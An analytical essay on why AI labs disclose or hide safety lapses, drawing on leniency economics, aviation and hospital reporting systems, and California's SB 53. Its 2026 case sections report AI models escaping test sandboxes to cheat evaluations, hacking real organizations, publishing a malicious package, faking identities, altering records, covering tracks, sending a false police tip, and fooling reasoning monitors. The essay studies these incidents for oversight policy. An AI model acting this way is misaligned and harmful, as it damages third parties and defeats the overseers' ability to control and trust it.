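The model suggests that a very small discount is enough for the lab that made a promise. That lab loses 15 by hiding a lapse, so outsiders only need to reduce the penalty for disclosing one from 16 to 15. The lab then comes forward, and because it still loses 15 when a lapse occurs, it keeps paying for better records.

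The common objection that leniency weakens deterrence is correct if the discount is too generous, because a company that can always confess for a small penalty has less reason to behave well. If outsiders cut the penalty for disclosure to 10, the lab would disclose its lapses, but better records would save it only 2, which is less than their price, so it would stop buying them. The records are worth buying as long as the penalty for a lapse is at least 12.5. A disclosure penalty between 12.5 and 15 therefore gives the lab reason both to disclose lapses and to pay for better records.

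Poor detection weakens deterrence, and leniency can be wrongly blamed for it. If the chance of discovery were 10 percent, a lab that hid a lapse would expect to lose 5, so outsiders would have to cut the penalty for disclosure to 5 before the lab would come forward. A penalty that small wouldn't persuade the lab to pay for better records. But a harsher penalty for disclosure wouldn't either, because the lab would hide the lapse and still expect to lose 5. Leniency in this case brings the lapse to light without weakening deterrence further.

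Journalists and customers can't calibrate their anger precisely, and no one coordinates them. Kaplow and Shavell offer a rougher guide. Confession should earn a larger reduction in penalty when the authority has little evidence, and a smaller one when it is already close to catching the violator. By that reasoning, a lab that volunteers a lapse nobody suspected deserves much more credit than one that confesses after a reporter has called.

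Kaplow and Shavell thought the penalty discounts actually offered for self-reporting were often too small, and gave this as one reason many people don't report. Others underestimate the penalty or the risk of getting caught, or don't realize they have broken a rule, like a firm that doesn't know one of its chemicals is regulated. Some know they are unlikely to be caught. AI labs are often in that position, since a test that was never run leaves little trace outside the company.

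### Protection for pilots who report

American aviation has offered a bargain of this kind since the 1970s. In December 1974 a TWA airliner crashed in the mountains of northern Virginia, killing 92 people. The following April the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which makes the safety rules and punishes violations, invited reports of hazards and mistakes. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, writes that this first attempt failed because pilots' and airline groups distrusted the FAA. They believed it had manipulated or omitted data they supplied for an earlier study of near collisions.

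The FAA then brought in NASA as a go-between. NASA receives the reports, removes anything that could identify the people involved and passes on what it learns. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) states that the FAA will not ask for the original reports, and that confidentiality has never been breached under NASA's management. However, NASA forwards reports of crimes and accidents with the names attached.

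Reporting a violation to NASA doesn't give a pilot complete immunity. If the FAA learns of the violation from another source, it can still record a finding against the pilot, but it waives the fine or suspension if the violation was inadvertent and didn't involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the pilot isn't competent to fly. The pilot must also have had no FAA finding of a violation in the previous five years, and must have sent NASA the report within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

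These conditions answer part of the objection about deterrence. A pilot who deliberately breaks a rule isn't protected by filing a report afterwards, and a pilot with a violation on record in the previous five years can't use the waiver again. The penalty for an honest mistake is much lower, but the threat of punishment does least to prevent mistakes of that kind.

Under the original, looser terms, one timely report protected everyone involved in an incident, including people who had not filed it. In 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, proposed ending what he called "blanket immunity" because the agency believed it was interfering with enforcement. Aviation groups objected at once. One told Congress that removing immunity would be "a return to ignorance", and Bond settled for a compromise.

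In a formal evaluation that year, the FAA gave mostly negative answers about whether the system had made flying safer, while the aviation groups reported significant benefits. Each side had an interest in its answer, since the FAA wanted to punish violations and the aviation groups represented the people it would punish. Eisenbraun does list some concrete results from the reports, including the resurfacing of a runway that was dangerously slick when wet and corrections to out-of-date charts.

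The aviation system is good evidence that protecting people who report mistakes can make them more candid. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, says that pilots often file reports to get the waiver, as Kaplow and Shavell's model would predict. It's harder to tell how much the waiver contributes by itself, because pilots also get confidentiality and a go-between they trust. It's also unclear whether some pilots take less care because they can report a mistake afterwards.

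The FAA makes a similar offer to companies, which resemble AI labs more than pilots do. AIN's *FAA Stresses Legal Protection of Voluntary Reporting Programs* (2023) quotes the agency's policy of forgoing civil penalties when a company detects a violation, discloses it and promptly fixes the cause. The repair requirement stops companies from treating disclosure as an easy substitute for compliance. The article also describes a separate program that collects over 100,000 reports a year through more than 900 agreements across the country.

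Labs would have trouble copying the arrangement for pilots. NASA can make one pilot among many thousands anonymous, but readers could probably guess which of a dozen labs had reported an unusual failure. The FAA can also promise leniency because it imposes the fines itself. Much of what a lab fears is bad press and losing customers and job applicants, and no agency can promise to prevent those. A lab could report its lapses confidentially to an outside body, which might spread the lessons, but the public could not then hold the lab to its promise.

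### What staff tell their managers

Before a company can decide whether to disclose a lapse, someone who works there has to mention it. Amy Edmondson, who studies how teams learn, discovered the importance of this by accident in the early 1990s, in a study she expected to show that well-led hospital units made fewer medication errors. Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* describes her 1996 paper on the study in detail.

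Investigators followed eight randomly selected units in two urban teaching hospitals for six months. They reviewed patients' charts and visited the units every day, and staff could also report errors in confidence. Edmondson separately surveyed nurses, doctors and pharmacists about their units, and 159 of the 289 replied. The units had between 2.3 and 23.7 drug errors per thousand patient days. To her surprise, the units that rated their nurse managers as better coaches had more errors, with a correlation of 0.74, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly.

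Several details suggest that staff under good managers hid fewer mistakes, rather than making more. The correlation with coaching was 0.79 for errors that came to light only because somebody volunteered them. It was 0.31 for errors that the chart reviews also found, which could easily be chance with only eight units. Harmful drug reactions that didn't involve human error had no relationship with leadership. The pattern also held when Edmondson took the severity of illness into account, so the better-led units weren't just treating sicker patients.

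She also sent in a second researcher, who had seen neither the error counts nor the survey. He ranked the units by how openly they discussed mistakes, and his ranking closely matched the error rates except for one unit. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said the manager made her feel "on trial". Harvard Magazine quotes a nurse from a punitive unit who "was made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad".

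Edmondson wrote that actual errors were "confounded inextricably" with detected ones, so the study can't show whether the open units also made fewer real mistakes. Staff's ratings of their own willingness to report correlated less strongly with the error rate (0.55), and that correlation wasn't statistically significant by her standard.

Later research in hospitals had similar findings. AHRQ PSNet's *A study of error reporting by nurses* (2023) summarizes a survey of more than 650 nurses and nurse managers, which found that staff speak up more when leaders include them and they feel safe. A Belgian study is more relevant to whether strict standards discourage reporting. According to Infection Control Today, the study surveyed 54 nursing teams in four hospitals about whether head nurses' actions matched what they told staff to do, and followed up six months later. HealthLeaders reports that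 nurses who felt safe admitting mistakes were more likely to report them, and that a lower error rate and a stronger commitment to safety rules followed. Because these nurses were also more likely to report mistakes, concealment is an unlikely explanation for the lower error rate.

This research supports Karnofsky's worry that fear stops people from admitting mistakes, though it concerns blame from a manager, and none of the hospitals had made a public promise. At a lab, executives embarrassed by a broken promise may blame the staff responsible. The next team to miss a test may then say nothing, which would keep the company from fixing the problem. Anthropic lets staff report breaches of its policy anonymously, which should help if they trust the process. The Belgian results suggest that a lab needn't lower its standards for staff to admit mistakes, provided its managers follow those standards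 themselves and respond constructively when someone does.

### Which companies keep promises to police themselves

The best evidence that promises can lead to real care comes from pollution control. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had committed to finding and correcting their own violations, and Short and Toffel examined which of those followed through.

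Facilities were more likely to do so when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. This fits the lab example, where close inspection raises q, and a higher q makes both disclosure and prevention more worthwhile. Scrutiny of competitors matters for AI too, because a lab has less to lose by being careful if its rivals are watched just as closely.

Facilities were also more likely to follow through if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. This second finding fits the example less well, because in the example a larger penalty never makes the lab less careful. Short and Toffel argue that organizations have motives other than avoiding punishment, and that regulators can strengthen or undermine those motives. But the facilities that volunteered without a threat may have been the ones that already wanted to comply.

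Facilities with poor legal compliance records were significantly less likely to keep their promises. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can build on a company's existing good intentions but can't replace ordinary enforcement. Their study gives qualified support to the view that promises make labs more rigorous, but it supports the sceptics when nobody is monitoring the company or the company is careless.

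### Saying less and promising less

A company can also avoid blame without hiding any failure. Strategic silence means withholding true information about one's standards or performance to avoid being judged against it. In *Strategic Silence*, Carlos and Lewis (2017) examined companies that earned a certification for their environmental practices and then didn't publicize it. Their silence is puzzling because certification takes work and customers tend to like it. Carlos and Lewis argue that the companies wanted to avoid looking hypocritical, since advertising good practices invites people to search for exceptions.

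In a post for the LSE Business Review, Carlos and his co-author warned activists and policymakers that monitoring companies too eagerly could "stifle the very practices they intend to encourage". Their study is good evidence that fear of a hypocrisy charge makes companies quieter, but poor evidence that it makes them conceal failures, because these companies were keeping quiet about something they had done well. An AI lab would be doing the same if it tested its models more often than its policy requires and didn't mention it.

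These responses can look alike from outside, but they leave people with different things to check.

| Response to the risk of blame | Example | What outsiders can still check |
|---|---|---|
| Concealing facts | Recording an earlier date for a late test | Nothing, unless someone inside talks |
| Strategic silence | Running extra tests without announcing them | Whether the lab does what it has announced |
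| A vaguer promise | Changing "every six months" to "regularly" | Whether the lab tests at all |
| Fewer promises | Deleting the deadline | That the deadline has gone |
| Narrower tests | No longer testing for a kind of failure | The list of tests, if the lab publishes it |

A lab that falsifies a date is being dishonest, and it leaves outsiders relying on a safeguard that failed. Deleting a deadline in public is not dishonest in itself, because the lab has told everyone what it is doing. The lab may have a good reason, and outsiders who disagree can complain, work elsewhere or ask a regulator to step in.

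Better detection works well against concealment but does little to stop labs from making vaguer or fewer promises. A lab that has promised only to test "regularly" can't be three days late, so there is no lapse for an investigator to find. Better detection may even encourage labs to promise less. In the example, raising q from 0.3 to 0.5 gets the lab to disclose, but it also raises the lab's loss from a lapse from 15 to 16, which gives the lab slightly more reason not to make the promise.

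Narrower tests are the most worrying of the softer responses because they leave the lab knowing less. Suppose people are more forgiving of a lapse the lab hadn't noticed, so that the lab loses 30 instead of 50 if the lapse comes out. With a 30 percent chance of discovery, a lab that never checks expects to lose 9 from each lapse, while one that checks and finds the lapse expects to lose 15, so blame alone gives the lab a reason not to check. The lab also has less reason to prevent lapses, since better records would save it only 1.8. Karnofsky described a similar pressure on threshold decisions, but here the lab avoids an unwelcome result by not running the test.

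Outsiders can make ignorance a weaker excuse by treating a failure to check as a lapse in itself. A lab that has promised to review its compliance every year and publish the result can't plead ignorance without admitting that it skipped the review. A review like this led Anthropic to disclose its late tests in 2024.

The climate research described earlier offers more direct evidence of companies keeping quiet about failures. Most companies known to have missed their targets didn't admit it in their sustainability reports, which is closer to concealment than leaving out good news is. But they had little to fear from the press, so the threat of heavy blame can't be the whole explanation, and some may have kept quiet because it was easy and nobody asked.

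None of the studies reviewed here follows companies over time to see whether they make vaguer or fewer promises after being criticized for breaking one. There is some testimony from the AI labs. Karnofsky regrets that the 2023 policy was so ambitious, and Anthropic later decided to promise less outside review than it had planned. Companies whose policies specialists read line by line probably respond to blame more often by promising less than by falsifying a record, because promising less is much less risky and a lawyer would recommend it.

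Outsiders could make vague policies less attractive by judging every lab against the same questions, whatever each has promised. They could ask when a lab last tested its newest model, what it tested for and who checked the results. A lab with a vague policy would then have to answer or visibly decline, and it would gain less from having promised nothing.

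## How the lab failures disclosed in 2026 were received

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google admitted that their models had entered other organizations' computers during tests. The incidents were similar, but the companies had quite different reputations for safety, so comparing the reactions is a rough way to check whether promises add to the blame for a failure.

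### One disclosure led to another

Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had broken into its systems, and five days later OpenAI confirmed that its models had done it, according to Straight Arrow News' *Frontier AI models escaped testing safeguards as Trump weighs regulations*. The models had used a previously unknown software flaw to get out of a sealed test environment. Gioino (2026) writes in *'We can't trust them completely'* that they did it to cheat on an evaluation, and that OpenAI's agents had passed notes to one another for months beforehand.

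The news prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organizations. In each test, the model had to retrieve data hidden on a fictional network. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but it did, because Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the tests, had misunderstood each other.

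One model attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Another, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. Fifteen real systems ran the package in the hour or so it was available, and the model used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's infrastructure. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after identifying the company as real.

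Anthropic identified all three cases on July 24, began notifying the affected organizations on July 27 and published its report on July 30. Six days from identification to publication is quick, but the earliest break-ins dated from April, and neither of the two victims Anthropic had managed to reach had noticed anything.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had no threshold for hacking, so the company broke no specific promise on this point. Critics still objected to the poor containment, but they relied little on Anthropic's own policies. Representative Lori Trahan complained about voluntary rules in general, saying "We can't run AI safety on the honor system", according to CFO Dive. Elon Musk said such incidents would happen frequently as AI became smarter, Common Dreams reported.

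Anthropic had cited its own search as one way in which its case differed from OpenAI's. In a letter of September 2, Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, pointed out that the search began two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the break-ins (Casar, 2026). Both descriptions are fair, since Anthropic searched late but without having been accused of anything. Casar's letter was possible only because Anthropic had searched.

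### Anthropic's changing explanation

In July Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the fault lay more in how people had set up the tests than in how the models were inclined to behave. It was less sure in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31. Anthropic still blamed weak operational security but added two faults in the models. They may have interpreted evidence in whatever way let them carry on, and they were willing to do harm to finish a narrow task.

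On September 9 Anthropic called the behavior misaligned and said it should not have made "such strong claims about what Claude believed" based on what Claude said. Its researchers had re-run the PyPI case from various points, editing what the model saw. Stronger hints that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention possible harm but didn't meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence that the internet was real was unambiguous.

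In July, Anthropic cited the research model's decision to stop as a reason for cautious optimism. In September, the company also conceded that this may have been luck, because the model kept attacking in most of the re-runs. Two of the four differences that Anthropic had claimed between its own incidents and OpenAI's had therefore weakened within six weeks, and Anthropic itself reported this.

The September report also disclosed a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January. The July search had missed a set of transcripts, and Anthropic found them in August while assembling records for METR, which had agreed to investigate.

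A correction like this gives reporters a second story, and KSL's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review* put the failure of the first search in its headline. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* was less critical of Anthropic than the company had been of itself. It said that the test environment had "lied to the model by accident, and the model believed it", which is close to the explanation Anthropic had just withdrawn. Neither article focused on Anthropic's admission that it had been too kind to its own model.

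A letter Anthropic sent to Congress made that admission matter more to people who follow AI safety closely. According to Nathan Calvin's list of grievances, which Mowshowitz reproduces, Anthropic wrote that the incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration, "rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Ethan Perez, a researcher at Anthropic, said publicly that the letter was a mistake and did not give the company's best understanding. Anthropic later walked back the letter.

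The sentence in the letter is defensible if read literally, because Anthropic's September assessment found no sign that any model had pursued a goal beyond its assigned task. But by the company's own account, recklessness and biased reasoning are also forms of misalignment, and a legislator would probably take the letter to mean that the models were fine and the fault was in the setup around them. Someone at Anthropic understood this, or had at least read the company's posts more carefully than whoever drafted the letter.

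Calvin's nine items include the letter but not the break-ins. That fits the experiments on hypocrisy, in which people objected mostly to being misled. It may also just reflect the list's purpose, since Calvin was asking what kind of company Anthropic was, and deliberate choices are better evidence of that than accidents.

### A British test and a false tip

The next disclosure was outside Anthropic's control. On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that models had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during its hacking tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs, and KEYT, a California television station, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for others. In the worst case, an agent invented several identities to persuade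 human reviewers to accept malicious code into a public software project. After someone challenged it, the agent altered earlier records, according to KRDO.

This time the testers had deliberately switched on internet access, as was then their usual practice. Anthropic first responded that the models had run under "deliberately permissive conditions", with safeguards removed and no specific limits on how they could use the internet. This was true, and like the July report, it emphasized the test conditions. The company's full assessment of what the incident revealed about the model followed on October 23, eleven weeks after the institute's report.

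Anthropic had meanwhile published another report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, on October 9, 2026. It described four kinds of misbehavior on real websites, some of which belonged to American government agencies. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got around a token or fee requirement to reach restricted data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its browsing. Anthropic said the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less serious than the break-ins. It had briefed the White House and notified each agency, but did not name the organizations, partly at their request.

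On July 18, a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was working through example tasks on randomly chosen webpages when it filled in a form on the Philadelphia police department's site for unsolved murders. "I may have information regarding this case," it wrote, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The website marked the tip as spam, and no detective received it. The department identified itself as the one involved.

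Philadelphia police learned from Anthropic on October 7 that its AI had submitted a false homicide tip. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes their reminder that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families". The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (2026) covers the dispute over the delay, which the police called "unacceptable". CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) kept to the police department's description, while Landymore (2026), in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*, led with the department's anger.

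Most of the delay seems to have come from Anthropic not noticing the tip. The police heard about it 81 days after the model sent it. Mitchell's (2026) *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* relays a report that Anthropic took more than two months to discover the tip, which would leave at most 19 days between finding out and telling the police. Nineteen days would still be a long wait when the false tip is about a murder. But telling the police sooner after discovery would have removed less than a quarter of the delay, while better monitoring could have removed most of it.

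| Failure | When it happened | When the company found it | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models enter Hugging Face | By mid-July | Staff saw warning signs in late May | July 16, from Hugging Face |
| Three break-ins by Claude models | From April | July 24 | July 30 |
| A fourth break-in by a Claude model | January | August | September 9 |
| False tip in Philadelphia | July 18 | After mid-September | October 9 |

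The late-May date comes from Casar, who cites OpenAI's technical report. A team at OpenAI noticed the models communicating without authorization, but nobody passed on how much it mattered. At both companies, the longest delays came before anyone in a position to disclose the problem had understood it. Fear of blame might explain why a company hadn't looked harder for a problem, but it can't explain why the company didn't disclose one it didn't know about.

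After these disclosures, Anthropic paused hacking tests of unreleased models until it had built a system that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, and it asked outside testers to adopt the same kind of precautions. After the October cases, it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It also conceded that a company-wide security drive, begun in April, had overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". About 150 product engineers had joined that drive, and its listed results include tighter control over access to model weights and customer data. This resembles Karnofsky's worry that effort goes to the dangers a company has already decided to measure, although here the priorities came from the company's security team rather than a published promise.

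### Whether stronger promises drew harsher criticism

The cleanest comparison is between Rep. Greg Casar's letters to OpenAI and Anthropic, which he wrote on the same days about the same sort of event. Twenty-nine lawmakers signed the letter to OpenAI on August 10, according to Reuters' *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (2026). Twenty-one signed the letter to Anthropic, according to a press release from Casar's office, *Casar Leads Demand for Information from Anthropic About Security Incidents* (2026). The first sentence of that press release names OpenAI as the recipient of the demand, apparently by mistake, so his staff can't have distinguished very sharply between the two.

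OpenAI and Anthropic both replied to Casar. *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026) quotes from his answers. He called each company's response "insufficient", said it had failed to release the logs, and used the same sentence to accuse each of not treating the incidents seriously enough. He told OpenAI that its reply revealed "significant security errors", and he told Anthropic that it had not fully answered most of his questions, including how often its models had acted outside their authorized limits in the past year.

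Casar's letter to Anthropic compared the company with OpenAI and didn't mention Anthropic's own safety policy. OpenAI had quarantined the model at the center of its incident, held back its largest planned training run and published a full technical report on August 26. Casar asked whether Anthropic would take comparable steps. A lab can evidently be held to a standard that a rival has just met, even if it never promised to meet that standard itself.

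He also did not mention what may have been a missed deadline. On July 30 Anthropic said it would release a lightly redacted transcript of the PyPI attack within a week. On September 2 Casar was still complaining about missing logs, and on September 9 Anthropic announced that it was releasing the transcript. If that was its first release, it came nearly five weeks late, and a critic could easily have proved that Anthropic broke its promise.

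Even if Anthropic and OpenAI were criticized equally, Anthropic might have been judged more harshly because of its reputation, since its failures were milder. OpenAI's models broke out of a sealed environment, and Sam Manning, a researcher at GovAI, told reporters that they tried to cover their tracks. The Claude models in Anthropic's four cases used access that was already open, and the company found no attempt to hide this. Casar's letter suggests another explanation for his criticism, that he thought Anthropic had answered fewer of his questions.

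Other differences could have made the reception harsher for either company. OpenAI is better known and disclosed first, when the story was new. Anthropic's report came nine days later, while the White House was drafting a voluntary framework for advanced models, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) expected the report to intensify an existing debate about AI and security. The lawmakers were House Democrats, who may have sympathized with a company that had fought with the administration. A comparison of two companies with this many differences can't isolate the effect of a promise.

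Meta and Google should be useful comparisons because both have weaker reputations for safety than Anthropic. CNN reported Meta's case in August in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), and The Indian Express reported Google's in September in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). Anthropic's July report also gave a total of three companies, so it would be useful to compare the number of articles and official letters about Google's case and Anthropic's. Nobody appears to have published such a count. It would need to be corrected for fatigue, because Google was the fourth company in about two months to make such an admission.

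When the break-ins became public, Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) treated them as a problem with how labs secure their tests, one shared with OpenAI. Journalists could also have written about hypocrisy. In June, before any of the break-ins came to light, Stan (2026), in *Anthropic's AI safety paradox*, had set Anthropic's warnings about AI beside its weakened safety pledge and the government's withdrawal of its leading models. She wrote that no company had seen its warnings "turned against it quite so brutally".

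Anthropic received extra criticism because of its safety commitments, mainly from specialists, who objected to what the company said about the break-ins. Congress and the police were angry about the break-ins themselves and about how little and how late they had heard. If this pattern holds, a lab that has made strong safety promises has more to fear from giving a misleading account of an accident than from the accident itself.

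### Smaller failures that Anthropic reported itself

Most of Anthropic's lesser failures are publicly known only because the company disclosed them. In October 2024 it admitted that it had finished tests three days late and had run some of them badly, and the admission seems to have drawn almost no reaction. Neither Casar's letter nor Calvin's list mentions it, though both were about more recent events. This slightly eases the worry that a published deadline will turn every slip into a scandal, but there is also little sign that candor earns a company trust.

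The August 2026 Risk Report contained more serious material. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes two failures on platforms that outside contractors used. In the first, contractors' chats ran without the bioweapon filters. In the second, a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. This access remained possible for several weeks, and for about two of them it included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the filters that block dangerous biology. After an outsider alerted Anthropic in April, the company contained the problem within 90 minutes.

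These failures relate much more directly to a promise than the break-ins do. Protection against people seeking biological weapons is among the firmest duties remaining in Anthropic's policy, although whether the contractors' chats breached it may depend on which exemptions the company had approved. The Next Web ran an alarmed headline above a fairer article. It said that a safety report correcting the previous one "is not a common document", and it accepted Anthropic's statement that nobody had taken model weights or reached customer data. Casar, writing soon afterwards, didn't mention these failures.

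Casar cited the August 31 post to thank Anthropic for agreeing to work with METR, but ignored several other admissions in it. Anthropic had accidentally trained some models on their own written reasoning, which it tries to avoid because it might teach them to hide their thinking. It had also flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in its main training mix for defects, and some human reviewers had wrongly dismissed warnings from its monitoring system. These problems are arguably more worrying than a message to the police that was caught by a spam filter.

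The failures that drew the most blame had an identifiable victim, or at least someone entitled to feel insulted. How close they came to breaking a commitment seems to have mattered much less. One practical reason is that an affected party such as a police department can issue a statement, while a specialist has to explain why a flawed training environment matters. A lab worried mainly about its image could report technical lapses quite freely, and would be most tempted to keep quiet about cases where an outsider had a right to know.

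### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On October 9, the same day as Anthropic's report on real websites, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

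The researchers dispute that and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly right, since someone whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still send it something the rules forbid. The public statements don't establish what the researchers passed on or whether OpenAI had tolerated similar sharing with people less likely to criticize it, and outsiders would need to know both to choose between the accounts.

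Even if OpenAI's investigation was entirely fair, cautious employees might now say less to METR, because they saw the punishment and most of them presumably haven't seen the evidence. The hospital studies suggest the same effect. OpenAI could reduce it by stating in advance what its staff may tell an evaluator.

Anthropic's agreement with METR lets employees share confidential information with the investigators and gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. The agreement covers one investigation, initially for eight weeks, and Anthropic's description of it can't show how freely staff speak in practice. But employees are safer with written permission than if they had to guess which conversations count as a breach of trust.

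### The failures nobody can count

All of these cases became public because someone noticed them. Hugging Face detected an intruder, OpenAI then admitted responsibility, OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its records, and the request for transcripts for METR turned up one more break-in. If Hugging Face's security team had missed the attack, as the victims Anthropic reached had missed theirs, several of these failures might still be unknown. Alan Chan, another GovAI researcher, was referring to this kind of dependence when he said of the labs, "We can't trust them completely to tell us about the safety of models."

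The number of failures a lab has reported is a bad measure of how careful it is. Suppose a hypothetical lab has 5 serious incidents in a year, searches all its records and has an 80 percent chance of spotting each incident. It will report about 4. Another lab has 20 incidents but keeps few records and spots only 5 percent of them, so it will report about 1. The second lab will look safer despite having four times as many incidents, even though it reported everything it found. A lab that found its incidents and hid them all would look safer than either, because it would report none.

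Repeated searches give a rough estimate of how many incidents a lab has missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then count the marked fish in a second catch. If the first search finds *a* items and the second finds *b*, with *m* found both times, the estimated total is *ab*/*m*. Anthropic's first search found 3 break-ins. Its later and much wider search, which began with 481 million transcripts, found 4, including the original 3. The estimated total is therefore 3 × 4 / 3 = 4, which would mean none remain hidden.

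That is too comforting, because the method assumes that the two searches were independent. Anthropic relied on AI to review transcripts both times, and by the second search it knew what it was looking for. If one AI reviewer misses an incident, the next may well miss it too. Anthropic found that monitors that read a model's reasoning would have missed the PyPI attack, because the reasoning convinced them that the environment was simulated. Chan called the AI tools that investigators had used to review agents' records "super, super unreliable".

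A wide search can also find incidents that the published account leaves out. On September 9, Anthropic said its search had found no other cases of similar or worse severity. The false tip in Philadelphia had happened more than seven weeks earlier. Anthropic considers it much less severe than the break-ins, so the statement may have been accurate, but a reader could easily have concluded that there were no other incidents to report.

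A safety promise can raise the number of failures a lab reports by making it search its records harder, or lower the number by making it hide failures. A lab with few reported failures may be careful, secretive or simply not looking, and readers can't tell which from the public record. It would help to know how much each lab had searched. Casar asked Anthropic which models, which kinds of test and what period its 141,006 runs covered, and says he didn't get a full answer. A lab that has reported no break-ins should be asked the same questions.

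## What changes when a promise becomes a legal duty

Representative Greg Casar could ask Anthropic how widely it had searched its records, but he couldn't make the company answer. State attorneys general have more power because they can issue subpoenas and sue. Since January 2026, California's attorney general has also been able to seek fines from large AI companies that don't follow their own safety frameworks.

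### What SB 53 requires

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text of the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The law's main duties apply to companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and then comply with it. Catastrophic risk here means the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten topics, including capability thresholds, outside testing and the risks of using its models internally.

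Legislators let companies decide what their safety frameworks contain. A framework with few tests and high thresholds can satisfy the law if the company describes it honestly and follows it. Tyler Johnston, who founded the watchdog group the Midas Project, said the legal minimum was to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

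The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how a company manages that risk, and whether a large company is following its framework. It exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, which should protect a company that gives an honest first explanation of an accident and later corrects it, as Anthropic did in September 2026. The exemption gives less protection to a carefully worded half-truth, because an accurate statement can still mislead people.

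A company that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days after the change to publish the new text and a justification, so outsiders get no advance notice. A company could loosen a rule, release a model under the looser version and explain the change almost a month later, although it would have to publish a summary of the model's risk assessments by the day of release. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is stricter than the law here, since the company must publish a new edition by the day it takes effect.

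The law treats the five kinds of event that headlines run together quite differently.

| Event | Position under SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Accident | The company must report it only if it meets a narrow definition |
| Missed goal | No violation, unless the framework made the goal a requirement |
| Lapse | A violation, with no exception for honest mistakes |
| Revision | Lawful if the company publishes it with a justification within 30 days |
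| Concealment | A violation if it involves a misleading statement or an unreported incident that meets the definition |

The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious it is, and only the attorney general can sue for it. Even for the smallest company covered, $1 million is less than a day's revenue, so the fine alone is unlikely to decide whether a lab delays a major model. An official finding that a lab broke its own safety rules would probably hurt it more than the fine.

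### Which incidents companies have to report

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The reports are exempt from public records requests, and from 2027 the office will publish anonymized information about them each year. This arrangement resembles NASA's reporting system for pilots.

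Companies must report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and property damage counts only on the catastrophic scale. This is narrower than Fortune's (2026) description of the duty as covering a loss of control that leads to "injuries or damages". Companies must also report a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI's July break-in might qualify, but the false tip to the Philadelphia police would not. Anthropic's four break-ins probably wouldn't either, because the company found no attempt at concealment.

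The 15-day reporting period starts only when the company discovers an incident, so the law does little about the longest delays of 2026, which came before anyone in charge had understood what happened. A company that searches its records carefully also takes on reporting duties it would have avoided by not looking.

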